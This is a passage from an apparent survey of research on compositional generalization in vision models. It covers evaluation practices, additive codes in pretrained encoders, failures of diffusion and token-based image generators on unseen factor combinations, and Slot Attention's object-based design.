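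The result also depends on which version of a network is tested, because accuracy on hidden combinations goes up and down during training. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* uses the version that does best on the test set itself. This deliberately gives the networks every advantage, so their failures are more convincing and their successes less so. *Scalable Evaluation* selects versions by their accuracy on familiar combinations, and these scored on average 9.26 points below the best version on the test set. Setting aside one more combination from the training data to guide the choice worked slightly worse, at 9.97 points below.

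Finally, chance can decide the outcome. On the shape and size test, ResNet-50 averaged 10.79 per cent over five runs with a standard error of 10.79, as it would if four runs scored zero and one scored 54 per cent. The choice of hidden combinations is a separate source of chance, and repeated runs on the same split can't show its effect. *COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can combine operations such as rotating and shifting a shape. It repeats each setting with five different sets of operations, because some may be easier than others.

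### What a paper has to report

The three main studies differ in nearly all of these respects.

| | Schott and colleagues | *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* | *Scalable Evaluation* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors that define the hidden cells | 2 to 4 | 2 | 3 to 6 |
| Hidden cells | one corner of the grid | all cells outside a diagonal band | all cells with more than *c* high values |
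| Share in training | 26% to 32% of images | *k*/*n* of cells | about 60% of images |
| Score | R², averaged over factors | accuracy, averaged over two factors | share of images with every factor right |
| Version tested | after a fixed number of steps | best on the test set | best on familiar combinations |

The exact list of training cells is the most useful information a paper can publish. Readers can use it to work out what share of cells was used for training, whether every pair and triple of factor values appears and in how many contexts, and how far each held-out cell is from its nearest training cell. They also need the number of images per cell to separate the effect of coverage from the effect of quantity.

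A paper should report the score for each factor separately, alongside the score on familiar combinations and the score for guessing. A score below guessing suggests a shortcut, and averaging over several factors can hide that score. The paper should also state how the tested version of the network was chosen and give the result of every run for several different sets of held-out combinations.

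## Pretrained vision models and additive representations

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, networks trained from scratch generalized well to unseen combinations mainly when training covered more than three quarters of the grid, and at that coverage their representations had become nearly additive. Large pretrained models were trained on far more varied images than any such grid contains, so their representations might already be additive. If so, a simple classifier on top of them should need to be trained on very few combinations to generalize to the rest.

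### Adding and subtracting codes

An additive, or *linearly factored*, code is a sum of one vector per factor value. Suppose these vectors are

red = (2, 1), blue = (0, 3), circle = (1, 0), square = (4, 2).

The code for a red circle is then (3, 1), for a blue circle (1, 3) and for a blue square (4, 5). Anyone who knows these three codes can work out the fourth:

red square = red circle + blue square − blue circle = (3, 1) + (4, 5) − (1, 3) = (6, 3).

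Adding the representations of a red circle and a blue square, then subtracting that of a blue circle, cancels "blue" and "circle" and leaves "red" and "square". *FiLM* used the same arithmetic on its network settings to answer questions about cyan cubes.

A code can be additive without being disentangled. In this example, both numbers change when either the colour or the shape changes. The code is still additive because going from blue to red shifts it by (2, −2) whatever the shape.

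### Two combinations per value

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* proves that if a representation is additive, two training combinations per factor value are enough to build a linear classifier that classifies every unseen combination correctly. For the paper's dataset of 60 animals and 60 backgrounds, that would be 120 of the 3,600 combinations.

The proof starts by averaging the codes of all images in each training cell, which evens out other factors such as position. Each average is the sum of two unknown vectors, one for each of the cell's two values. With *n* values per factor, there are 2*n* unknown vectors and 2*n* equations. Solving them gives a vector for every value, and adding the two vectors for a cell's values gives that cell's average code, even if the cell was hidden. The values must also shift the code in different directions. If changing red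 to blue moved the code exactly as changing 0 to 1 did, no classifier could tell the two changes apart.

The proof treats the solution as unique, which is slightly wrong, because adding the same vector to every colour and subtracting it from every digit leaves all the sums unchanged. The error doesn't matter here, since the sums still give the right code for every cell.

In the grid of coloured digits from the previous section, the code for the hidden blue 0 equals green 0 − green 1 + blue 1, all of which are in the training set. Larger grids need longer chains of additions and subtractions.

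The next grid also gives every value two partners, but its training cells fall into two blocks.

| | Red | Green | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | training | training | hidden | hidden |
| Digit 1 | training | training | hidden | hidden |
| Digit 2 | hidden | hidden | training | training |
| Digit 3 | hidden | hidden | training | training |

No chain leads to a blue 0 here. If we add a nonzero vector to digits 0 and 1 and subtract it from red and green, all eight training codes stay the same, but the predicted code for a blue 0 changes. We need seven independent equations but have only six, three from each block, because the fourth cell in a block follows from the other three. A color classifier could also use the digit to choose between the pairs red/green and blue/yellow, which would make it right on every training image but wrong on every hidden one.

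Two combinations per value are therefore not enough in general. The result holds for the arrangement used in the proof because that arrangement is connected, meaning that one can get from any training cell to any other by moving along rows and columns and stopping only on training cells. If the arrangement is connected, 2*n* − 1 cells are enough, even if some values appear in only one combination. For example, all four digits in red plus a 0 in each of the other three colours would be enough.

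Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, reach the same condition without assuming an additive code. They assume instead that the probability of an image *x*, given its list of attributes *z*, has the form

p(*x* | *z*) ∝ exp(−E₁(*x*, *z*₁) − … − E*ₘ*(*x*, *zₘ*)),

where each "energy" E measures how badly the image fits one attribute. Their running example is a set of bird photographs in which training lacks waterbirds on land. If each combination is written as a string of zeros and ones, the missing one equals waterbird on water + landbird on land − landbird on water. They prove that a model of this form that matches the training combinations also matches every combination obtainable by such sums, with coefficients that add up to 1, and that no guarantee extends further. In the two-block grid, the only cells obtainable this way are the eight training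 cells.

The theorem assumes that every combination has some probability, however small, of producing any image. Noise-free renderings such as dSprites break this assumption, so the theorem is at best an approximation for them. Mahajan and colleagues also turn the idea into a training method. Their classifier learns one energy per attribute value, then replaces the training frequencies of the combinations with those expected at test time. An ordinary classifier would instead learn that combinations absent from training have zero probability. They report that their method handles missing combinations better than earlier methods for unevenly represented groups.

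### CLIP and DINO with two partners per value

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* applies a direct test based on the proposition to four pretrained encoders. One is a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. DINO and DINOv2 learned from images without labels, and CLIP learned to match images with their captions. The team froze each encoder, used two combinations per value to solve for each value's vector, and then used these vectors to classify the hidden combinations.

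No encoder was perfect, but the best one on each dataset scored above 90 per cent on at least one factor. The paper names colour, orientation, digit and background, but not size or animal type, as factors on which CLIP or DINOv2 did so. All four encoders scored above 90 per cent on the backgrounds of PUG, the set of rendered animals. On the photographs of MPI3D, every encoder was nearly perfect on colour and worse on shape.

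CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2 did best on size, shape, orientation and type of animal. A likely reason is that CLIP's training captions often mention colours, whereas DINO's training randomly changes the colours of images and rewards the network for encoding the altered versions similarly.

A low score on this test could mean that the code is not additive or that it carries little information about the factor. The team therefore also trained ordinary classifiers on the frozen codes. The table gives their percentage accuracy on FunnySprites, the set of irregular polygons. The non-linear classifiers have two extra layers.

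| Encoder | Linear, 25% of combinations | Non-linear, 25% | Linear, 93% of combinations | Non-linear, 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 59 | 55 | 79 | 82 |
| DINO | 60 | 67 | 80 | 92 |
| DINOv2 | 68 | 70 | 86 | 95 |
| CLIP | 61 | 64 | 76 | 84 |

With 14 values per factor, two partners per value is only 14 per cent of the grid. These classifiers were trained on 25 per cent and were still wrong about a third of the time or more. Part of the shortfall may come from the classifiers, since the proposition guarantees that a correct classifier can be calculated but not that ordinary training will find it. When trained from scratch on 93 per cent of the grid, a ResNet-50 had scored 80 per cent, so pretraining helped DINOv2 a lot and the ImageNet network hardly at all.

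As with LXMERT on CLEVR-CoGenT, pretraining may have included many of the held-out combinations. This possibility makes the successes weaker evidence of composition and the failures stronger evidence against it.

### What perfect composition would require

An additive code makes composition possible, but perhaps other codes do too. The same three researchers took up this question a year later. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, consider a frozen encoder with a linear readout for each factor, retrained on different sets of cells. They ask for three properties:

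- *Divisibility*: for every combination, there is some region of the code space that the readouts would classify as that combination.
- *Transferability*: readouts trained on any permitted set of cells classify the whole grid correctly.
- *Stability*: readouts trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every image.

Their theorem covers factors with two values each and readouts trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. The permitted training sets are either all sets with one cell more than half the grid, or all "crosses", each made up of a central cell and the cells that differ from it in exactly one factor. With ten factors, each training set therefore contains 513 or 11 of the 1,024 cells, respectively. Under these conditions, an encoder with all three properties must have an additive code in which the shifts for different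 factors are perpendicular.

The argument relies on the known fact that this kind of training settles on the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes. In a cross centred on the blue circle, the red circle is the only red example, so it must lie exactly on the edge of the margin. Moving the centre can make any other cell the only example of its colour. Stability requires the boundary to stay the same each time, so all red cells must be equally far from it, and all blue cells equally far on the other side. Changing the shape therefore moves the code parallel to the colour boundary.

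The widest margin between the two classes runs along the shortest line that joins them. Uselis and colleagues show that this line must join two cells that differ only in colour. The shift from blue to red is then the same for every shape, which makes the representation additive. This shift is also perpendicular to the boundary, and hence to any change of shape.

The small example from earlier shows that a code can compose perfectly and still fail the stability condition. Its colour shift is (2, −2) and its shape shift is (3, 2), which are not perpendicular. Readouts trained on any three of the four cells classify the fourth correctly, but the colour boundary depends on which cell is missing. It is perpendicular to (2, −3) when the red square or the blue circle is missing, and to (2, −2) when the blue square or the red circle is missing. If the vector for "square" were (4, 3) instead of (4,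 2), the shifts would be perpendicular and the colour boundary would be the same in all four cases.

Without stability, even additivity is not necessary. Uselis and colleagues construct codes that linear readouts can classify perfectly but that sums of per-value vectors fit poorly, with R² scores as low as 0.32. The word "requires" in their title is therefore accurate only in the ideal case where retraining on other cells changes no probability. They call stability an idealization and suggest relaxing it in future work. They also note that their theory retrains the readout while the encoder stays fixed, whereas in practice the encoder trains once, on one dataset.

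One of their results, which does not require stability, is that linear readouts can distinguish every combination only if the code has at least as many dimensions as there are factors, however many values each factor has. For example, three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, too few for the eight combinations of three two-valued factors.

### How additive the codes of real models are

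The same paper measures how close real encoders come to the ideal that the theorem describes. The team tested more than two dozen encoders, including versions of CLIP, DINO (up to DINOv3) and SigLIP, which learns from captions much as CLIP does. The images came from MPI3D, PUG and a coloured version of dSprites. The cosines in the table are average absolute values, so 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel.

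| Measure | Pretrained encoders | Untrained network | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² of the sum of per-value vectors | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.12 to 0.42 | 1 |
| Cosine between directions for different factors | 0.09 to 0.12 | 0.32 | 0 |

Within a single factor, where the theory makes no demand, the cosine was 0.53 to 0.55.

An R² score of 0.5 is not much evidence of an additive code by itself. The team rescaled the codes before scoring them so that every direction varied equally, because a few strong directions can otherwise dominate the score. Even after rescaling, a code with no information about the second factor scored 0.564 in one of their artificial examples, down from 0.991. It is more informative that every pretrained encoder scored higher than the untrained network on the same dataset.

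The cosines need a similar comparison because random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in 768 dimensions, the size of the code in one common version of CLIP, have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03. The pretrained encoders' directions are closer to perpendicular than the untrained network's, but not as close as random directions would be.

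Uselis and colleagues also trained linear readouts on 10 per cent of the combinations and tested them on others. Encoders with more additive representations were more accurate on unseen combinations in all three datasets, and the correlation persisted when they varied the training share from 0.1 to 99.9 per cent. This fits the theory, but a generally better encoder might be both more additive and more accurate without one causing the other. Sampling the training combinations at random also makes the test fairly easy, as Xu and colleagues showed with their random splits.

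The trend also appeared without trained readouts on a dataset of unusual adjective-noun pairs. For classifiers, the team used CLIP-style text embeddings of phrases such as "A picture of" followed by a noun. The evidence for perpendicular factors was weaker on these images. In one version of CLIP, the average cosine similarity was 0.07 between adjectives and nouns, compared with 0.10 among nouns and 0.14 among adjectives.

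### CLIP trained on known mixtures of styles

Testing whether CLIP itself composes requires controlling its training data. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models from scratch on a grid of object classes and visual styles. The styles were natural photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and very rough drawings called "quickdraw" images. The table gives accuracy on sketches of classes that the models had mostly seen only in other styles.

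| Training images | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5 |
| Photographs, and sketches of other classes in the test's answer list | 19.2 |
| Photographs, and sketches of classes outside the answer list | 27.1 |
| All styles except sketches | 30.1 |
| All styles, with sketches of other classes in the answer list | 28.1 |
| All styles, with sketches of classes outside the answer list | 36.9 |
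| All styles, including sketches of the tested classes | 44.3 |

A variety of styles helped far more than sketches did. Adding sketches of some classes made the model slightly worse at recognising sketches of the others. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model was taking a shortcut by assuming that any sketch shows one of the classes it has seen sketched. Accuracy rose by 8 to 9 points when they instead used sketches of classes that were not possible answers, so that the shortcut could not produce a wrong answer. But the replacement sketches came from a different collection, so some of the gain may be due to the drawings themselves.

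Generalization failed much more clearly on quickdraw images. A model trained on all the styles recognised 50.7 per cent of quickdraw images from classes it had seen in that style, but 1.7 per cent of those from classes it had not. The team first suspected that captions naming the style had encouraged the model to represent quickdraw images separately. Removing those captions brought the final representations of quickdraw images closer to those of other images, but accuracy on the unseen classes fell to 0.7 per cent.

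The difference seems to arise earlier in the network. Kempf and colleagues identified the neurons that contributed most to recognising each class in each style, and the connections between them. These circuits overlapped less between quickdraw and the other styles (similarity score 0.218) than among the other styles (0.268). If the network processes quickdraw images through largely separate circuits, what it learned about a class from photographs would help little in recognising quickdraw images of that class. However, the gap between the scores is modest, and the team did not test whether making the circuits overlap more would fix the problem.

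### Scenes with more than one object

In all of these tests, each image has one value of each factor. When an image contains two objects, adding their codes can lose which color belongs to which shape. In the example code, a red square and a blue circle give (6, 3) + (1, 3) = (7, 6), and a red circle and a blue square give (3, 1) + (4, 5) = (7, 6). An encoder that only added the objects' codes could not tell these scenes apart.

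*Auto-Comp* (2026) generates photorealistic images to test whether models such as CLIP attach properties to the right objects. Each test has a minimal version and a more realistic, contextual one, to separate a basic inability to do this from trouble with cluttered scenes. *CompoSET* (2026) uses pairs of images that differ by one labelled edit, of 16 possible types, so that a mistake can be traced to a single factor. Neither controls the tested models' training data, so a high score would not show that a model can generalize to unseen combinations.

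## Image generators asked for combinations they never saw

An image generator has to draw a red square, not just recognise it as an encoder does. In 2021, Montero and colleagues found that a decoder couldn't draw dSprites squares on the right of the image, even when given the true factor values. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* reduces that experiment to one shape and two factors, which makes the failure easier to trace.

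### Drawing one bright spot

The network receives two coordinates, *x* and *y*, and must draw a blurred spot at that position in a 28-by-28-pixel image. The training set leaves out every spot in a square block, either in the middle of the image or in a corner, but still includes each *x* and each *y* in other images. Separate input neurons carry the two coordinates, so the input is perfectly disentangled. The team tried several ways of coding a coordinate, including a single number and a separate neuron for each value.

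None of these codes solved the problem. For positions in the hidden block, the networks consistently drew several spots instead of one. The extra spots lined up with the requested *x* or *y*. Some networks got it partly right, but only near the edge of the block, where a spot overlaps with spots seen in training.

The team proposes that the network superposes training images, or adds them together. To check this, they gave a network the requested *x* with an average of all the training codes for *y*, then the requested *y* with an average of all the training codes for *x*. The sum of the two pictures looked much like the picture for the hidden position.

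They describe the pattern with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are:

K = κₓ + κᵧ − κₓκᵧ,

where κₓ is 1 if the two inputs have the same *x* and 0 otherwise, and κᵧ does the same for *y*. K is therefore 1 when the inputs share *x* or *y* or both. On a grid of nine positions with the middle one hidden, the similarity of each training position to the middle is as follows.

| | *x* = 1 | *x* = 2 | *x* = 3 |
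|---|---|---|---|
| *y* = 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *y* = 2 | 1 | hidden | 1 |
| *y* = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the network averages the training images using these similarities as weights, four images count for a quarter each, producing four faint spots around a dark centre. No other weights would produce a spot at the centre, because it is dark in all eight training images. Real networks often gave more weight to the training spots nearest the requested position, but the overlap between their pictures broadly followed this kernel.

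### How separate coordinates get mixed

The coordinates are separate when they enter the network, so something must combine them on the way to the pixels. To measure this, the team looked at how a layer's activity changes when *x* or *y* changes slightly. Their score is

1 − |*g*ₓᵧ| / (*g*ₓₓ + *g*ᵧᵧ),

where *g*ₓₓ and *g*ᵧᵧ are the squared sizes of the two changes and *g*ₓᵧ is their dot product. The score is 1 when the changes are perpendicular and 0.5, its lowest possible value, when they are identical.

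It fell gradually from layer to layer, and the layers distorted the hidden block especially strongly. The team attributes this to the network warping the plane of possible coordinates, which has no hole, to fit the set of training images, which has one. The task doesn't require any mixing, since moving a round spot sideways and moving it upwards change the pixels in perpendicular ways.

Another of their experiments suggests that mixing factors is not the whole cause of superposition. They trained a network to draw one handwritten 4 at every angle except those between 160 and 200 degrees, so only one factor varied. At the missing angles, the network drew a blend of the 4 at 160 degrees and the 4 at 200 degrees, although its layers showed no comparable distortion.

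### Two remedies

The first remedy changes the network so that each value of *x* and each value of *y* has its own learned picture, the same size as the output, and later layers combine the two. This worked only when training also penalised complicated pictures by pushing each one towards low rank, which means that a few row and column patterns are enough to describe it. The learned pictures then became stripes, vertical for *x* and horizontal for *y*, and the network could draw spots even in a hidden corner. Without the penalties, the network had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest on hidden ones.

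The second remedy adds images of single stripes to the training data. Each stripe shows one coordinate and leaves the other unspecified. A network trained only on stripes drew a cross at the requested position, including in the hidden corner. With some ordinary spots from outside that corner added to the training data, the network drew spots instead of crosses.

Stripes also greatly reduced the amount of data needed. For images *N* pixels wide, the number of spots needed to reach 90 per cent accuracy grew roughly as *N*³, so doubling the width required about eight times as many. The number of stripes needed grew only in proportion to *N*, as did the size of the mixed training set, which had 2*N* stripes and about 7*N* spots. However, the accuracy measure uses only the position of the darkest pixel, so a cross in the right place counts as correct.

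The stripes also make the test easier. A vertical stripe runs the full height of the image and passes through the hidden block, so the training images now include some with those pixels lit. The sum of a vertical and a horizontal stripe is brightest where they cross, so superposition now gives the right position. The remedy may therefore work mainly by supplying images for which superposition is nearly right, rather than by replacing superposition.

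The team doesn't present either method as a general solution. Both require knowing the factors in advance, and the experiments cover only small networks and very simple images. It is still unclear whether the methods would help large generators.

### What a sum of familiar parts can compute

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, give a mathematical reason to expect this kind of failure. They study kernel models, which keep their internal code fixed and learn only a linear readout. The prediction of such a model is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples,

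*f*(*x*) = Σ *a*ᵢ K(*x*, *x*ᵢ).

They assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many factor values they share. Suppose there are two factors. No training example shares both values with a held-out combination, so each one shares the first value, the second value or neither. The sum then splits into a part that depends only on the first value and a part that depends only on the second:

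*f* = *f*₁ + *f*₂.

For training combinations, the sum has an extra term, *f*₁₂, which lets the model learn any answer. With more than two factors, the sum for a held-out combination also includes a term for each smaller combination, such as a pair of values, that appeared in training.

This rules out some simple tasks. Suppose A and C belong to one group and D and F to another, and the model must decide whether two items belong together. If it has trained on none of these pairs, its outputs must satisfy

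*f*(A, C) + *f*(D, F) = *f*(A, F) + *f*(D, C).

The two pairs on the left belong together and the two on the right don't, so no additive model can score all four correctly. Intermediate examples, such as A with B and B with C, don't help.

The same argument applies to drawing spots. In a hidden block with columns *a* and *b* and rows *c* and *d*, the pixel in column *a* and row *c* should be bright when the spot is at (*a*, *c*) and darker when it is at any of the other three positions. For a small spot, additivity would require 1 + 0 = 0 + 0. A kernel model with a separate input neuron for each coordinate value therefore can't draw spots in such a block. The additive codes of pretrained encoders don't cause this problem when a classifier predicts a single factor, because the answer depends on only one value.

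Even when a sum can solve a task, training may not find the right one. Lippl and Stachenfeld had models add two hidden numbers, each between −4 and 4, after training on a limited set of pairs. On new pairs, the models' answers were too small by a constant proportion,

*m* = *ps* / (1 + (*p* − 2)*s*).

Here *p* is the number of values that are paired with every other value in training, and *s*, which is at most 0.5, is the code's weight on each single value rather than on the pair. If *s* is 0.4 and only the value 0 is paired with every other value, *m* is two thirds, and the model outputs 2.67 for 3 + 1. With three such values, it outputs 3.43. They call this a "memorization leak", because the model stores part of each training answer under its pair, and that part is missing when the pair is new.

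A shortcut in the training data can also interfere with generalization. In another task, a context signal determines which of two features decides the category. A sum can solve this task because every pairing of context and feature appears in training. But in the hardest version, the context alone predicts two thirds of the training answers, and a model that relies on it is wrong on every held-out combination. The kernel models scored either 100 per cent or zero, depending on their codes.

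Deep networks change their internal codes during training, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. Lippl and Stachenfeld still found the same patterns in convolutional networks trained on pairs of handwritten digits, and in ResNets and transformers trained on pairs of photographs. The networks' sums were too small, and their scores on the hardest context task were below chance. Moving two digits closer together made the convolutional networks' sums even smaller, probably because the same filters then covered both digits. Autoencoders have a similar difficulty with interacting factors.

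### The order in which a diffusion model learns combinations

Most current image generators are diffusion models. During training, they learn to remove noise from images. To make a new image, they start from pure noise and remove it step by step, guided by a description.

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained a diffusion model on circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. Of the eight combinations, training included only the large red circle and the three objects that differ from it in one property. The model eventually drew the other four correctly. It could draw the three that differ from the nearest training object in one property after about 20 passes through the training data, and the small blue triangle, which differs from every training object in at least two, after about 40. Until then, it had drawn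 small triangles in red, the more common colour in training.

The last ability appeared suddenly, which Okawa and colleagues explain with a simple model. If a task requires *n* skills, and each has a probability *p* of being learned at any step, the probability of having them all after *t* steps is

(1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ)ⁿ.

When each of three skills has a 50 per cent chance of being in place, all three are in place only 12.5 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent when each has a 90 per cent chance. The score rises suddenly partly because it is the product of the scores for shape, colour and size. Their average rises much more smoothly, but it gives a lot of credit to a triangle in the wrong colour.

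With a different training set of four objects, the model failed. The only small objects in that set were triangles, and when the team requested small circles the model drew small triangles. The training set arguably contained enough information to avoid this. In the arithmetic of additive codes, a small red circle equals

small blue triangle − large blue circle − large red triangle + 2 × large red circle,

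and all four objects on the right were in the training set. The diffusion model did not learn this solution. Further training on large blue triangles did not correct the error, and training on the missing circles made the model forget some of what it had learned.

### Continuous and discrete training targets

In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) used the same eight combinations to compare types of generator. They trained the generators on four combinations and ran separate tests on those that differ from the nearest training combination in one factor and those that differ in two.

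The main comparison is between DiT, a diffusion model built on a transformer, and MaskGIT, which treats an image as a grid of tokens from a fixed list. In training, MaskGIT fills in missing tokens by choosing from the list, much as a language model chooses a word, while DiT predicts continuous numbers. The table gives the percentage of images in which trained classifiers found every factor correct. The "token by token" models produce an image piece by piece in a fixed order.

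| Model | Training target | Familiar | One factor away | Two factors away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | continuous | 97.3 | 99.0 | 96.9 |
| MaskGIT | discrete | 85.6 | 52.4 | 0.7 |
| Token by token | continuous | 90.2 | 64.1 | 46.9 |
| Token by token | discrete | 86.7 | 38.5 | 6.2 |
| DiT with text descriptions | continuous | 74.2 | 71.4 | 48.4 |
| DiT with incomplete text descriptions | continuous | 76.6 | 62.5 | 1.6 |

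Choosing each factor at random would give 12.5 per cent, so MaskGIT's 0.7 per cent means it systematically drew something else. Changing the model's size, learning rate, batch size and training time did not help.

DiT and MaskGIT differ in several ways, so Farid and colleagues also tested intermediate designs. One model filled in missing pieces, as MaskGIT does, but predicted continuous values, and it generalized well. DiT also generalized well when it used images compressed by MaskGIT's kind of tokenizer. The largest improvement came from replacing the choice among tokens with a continuous prediction.

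Some of the gap between DiT and MaskGIT may reflect general quality, since DiT also did better on familiar combinations. The two token-by-token models are a fairer comparison. They differ by less than 4 points on familiar combinations and by about 40 on the hardest ones. It is unclear why the training target matters so much, but Farid and colleagues speculate that training a model to pick one correct token makes it harder for the network to keep the factors separate.

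The rows for text descriptions cover a setup closer to how people use image generators. The team replaced the exact factor values with sentences, which might describe a precise size only as "large", and sometimes left factors out, as captions often do. Even with a continuous target, incomplete descriptions in training reduced DiT's accuracy on the hardest combination to 1.6 per cent. When factor labels were incomplete, a typical error was generating a large red triangle instead of a large blue one.

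On 3D Shapes, DiT scored 100 per cent on every group of combinations, while MaskGIT scored 30 per cent on the hardest group. However, the training set included about 190 of the 240 combinations of colour, shape and size, according to the description of the split.

### Coverage and scenes with several objects

Sethi and colleagues varied coverage directly by training diffusion models from scratch on random selections of combinations. The table shows how often the models drew each factor correctly in held-out combinations.

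| Pair of factors | Factor scored | 25% coverage | 50% coverage | 75% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and position | colour | 97.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Position and shape | position | 97.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Position and shape | shape | 12.9 | 54.6 | 100.0 |
| Size and shape | size | 26.2 | 50.5 | 72.3 |
| Size and shape | shape | 34.4 | 82.5 | 93.7 |
| Shape and number of objects | shape | 13.3 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

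At low coverage, the models put objects in the right place but gave them the wrong shape, just as the autoencoders did on dSprites. With four possible shapes, 12.9 per cent is worse than guessing. The last row may partly reflect the scoring method, because most of those pictures contained touching objects, which the software counted as one.

For colour and shape, Sethi and colleagues also kept the total number of images fixed. Accuracy rose with the number of different combinations, while extra images of the same combinations gave no consistent benefit. Accuracy on held-out combinations was about 40 per cent when each shape appeared in two colours on average, and 100 per cent with six or more.

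*When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of training images did matter. Most of its scenes contain more than one object. The researchers paired ten colours with ten colours of a second object, ten numbers of objects, or ten directions from one object to another. They held out between one and eight of the ten pairings for each value. Accuracy on unseen pairs fell as they held out more, and rose when they increased the training set from 10,000 to 100,000 images.

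The errors varied with the task. Unseen colour pairs usually came out in similar colours, with purple shifting towards red or blue, and counts were typically off by one. Errors in direction had no clear pattern. With everyday objects such as laptops, the models often drew only one object when asked for an unseen pair. Jeong and colleagues argue that earlier successes relied on single objects with continuously varying properties, which fill the factor grid more densely than a list of eight combinations suggests.

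Another way to combine concepts is to merge a model's predictions for each one while it generates an image, without changing its training. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026) reports that standard diffusion models do this poorly when the result lies outside the distributions of the images being combined. It recommends changing the architecture or the training instead.

### Composing or patching together training images

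A correct picture of a new combination doesn't by itself show how the model made it. According to Farid and colleagues' account of work by Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli, convolutional diffusion models can build new images entirely from small patches copied from training images, and the results may look original.

Copying patches from training images can't easily explain how Okawa and colleagues' model learned to draw a small blue triangle. Blue appeared in training only on large circles, so the model had no blue corners to copy. But classifiers scored that picture, and they might accept a rough imitation of a triangle. Farid and colleagues tested their own classifiers by cutting real images into a two-by-two grid and shuffling the pieces. The classifiers still found every factor correct in 18.5 per cent of the shuffled images, so they would reject most badly assembled pictures, but not all.

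A more direct test compares each generated image with real ones, including some that show the combination held out of training. If the model mostly reproduces its training data, the closest real image should usually show a combination from training. Farid and colleagues applied this test to photographs of faces, with gender, smile and hair colour as the factors. For the hardest combination, the closest real image showed that combination for 27 per cent of DiT's pictures and 21 per cent of MaskGIT's. MaskGIT's figure rose to 31 per cent when it was also trained to predict continuous internal codes. All three figures are above the 12.5 per cent expected by chance if the eight combinations were equally common, but even the best model usually produced faces closer to some other combination.

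They also used the test on video models trained on driving scenes, with right turns by day and left turns at night held out. Each model received the first seven frames of a clip and generated the rest. For right turns by day, the closest real clip showed the correct combination 47 per cent of the time with a continuous target and 18 per cent with a discrete one. For left turns at night, the figures were 43 and 14 per cent, and chance was about 17 per cent. The discrete model's left turns at night were most often closest to right turns at night, which it had trained on. The opening frames already show the time of day and the start of the turn, so a model can do fairly well by continuing them, without combining the two factors itself.

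## Models that divide a scene into objects

An encoder that adds up the codes of the objects in a scene can lose the information about which colour belongs to which shape, as in the earlier example with two-number codes. Object-based models avoid this by keeping the codes in separate vectors called *slots*, each meant to describe one object.

### How Slot Attention works

*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced a popular way to fill the slots. A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, each describing a small region and its position. The slots start as random vectors drawn from a single learned distribution, so no slot is reserved for a particular kind of object. The model then refines the slots, normally over three rounds.

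Each round begins by scoring how well every region *i* matches every slot *j*. The score *M*ᵢⱼ is the dot product of the two vectors after learned linear maps, divided by a constant. A softmax over the slots turns the scores into shares:

*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*M*ᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(*M*ᵢₗ).

Each region's shares across the slots add up to 1, so a slot can only increase its share by reducing that of others. If a region has scores of 2, 0 and 0 for three slots, the first slot gets 79 per cent of it and the other two split the rest. Ordinary attention normalises over the regions instead, which would allow every slot to describe the same object.

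Each slot then receives an average of the region features, weighted by its share of each region, and a small recurrent network combines this average with the slot's previous value. If a slot has a slightly larger share of a red cube than the other slots do, this update makes it more like the cube, so its share grows in the next round. After the first round, a slot may still mix parts of several objects, but by the second, most slots represent a single object.

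The decoder draws each slot separately. It copies the slot to every point of a grid, adds the coordinates, and uses a convolutional network, the same one for all slots, to produce a colour picture *x*ₖ and a mask. A second softmax across the slots turns the masks into weights *m*ₖ for each pixel, and the final image is the blend

Σ *m*ₖ ⊙ *x*ₖ,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Training only compares this blend with the original image, without any labels for the objects.

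Locatello and colleagues measured how well the masks matched the true objects, on a scale from 0 for random grouping to 100 for a perfect match. Slot Attention scored 98.8 on CLEVR scenes with up to six objects, while an ordinary network that filled the slots in a fixed order scored 60.4. Colour seems to help when shapes overlap, since Slot Attention scored 91.3 on images of several coloured dSprites shapes but 69.4 when all the shapes were white.

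### New sets of objects and new combinations of properties

Papers on object-based models often fail to distinguish between two tests. In the first, the model sees familiar objects together for the first time, such as a red square with a blue circle after training on scenes that each contained only one of them. In the second, it sees an object with a new combination of familiar properties, such as a red circle after training only on red squares and blue circles. CLEVR's swapped-colour test is the second kind.

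Slot Attention directly addresses generalization to new sets of objects. Because the same networks encode and draw every object, the slot for a blue circle should be much the same whatever else is in the scene. A model that handles objects separately needs to learn only CLEVR's 96 kinds of object, rather than the far larger number of sets they can form.

The design can also work with numbers of objects not seen in training. Locatello and colleagues trained a model with seven slots on scenes of up to six objects, then tested it with 11 slots on scenes of up to ten. It still separated the objects well, and it did better with more rounds of attention than were used in training. In a version trained to predict the objects' properties, accuracy fell gradually as the number of objects rose from six to ten.

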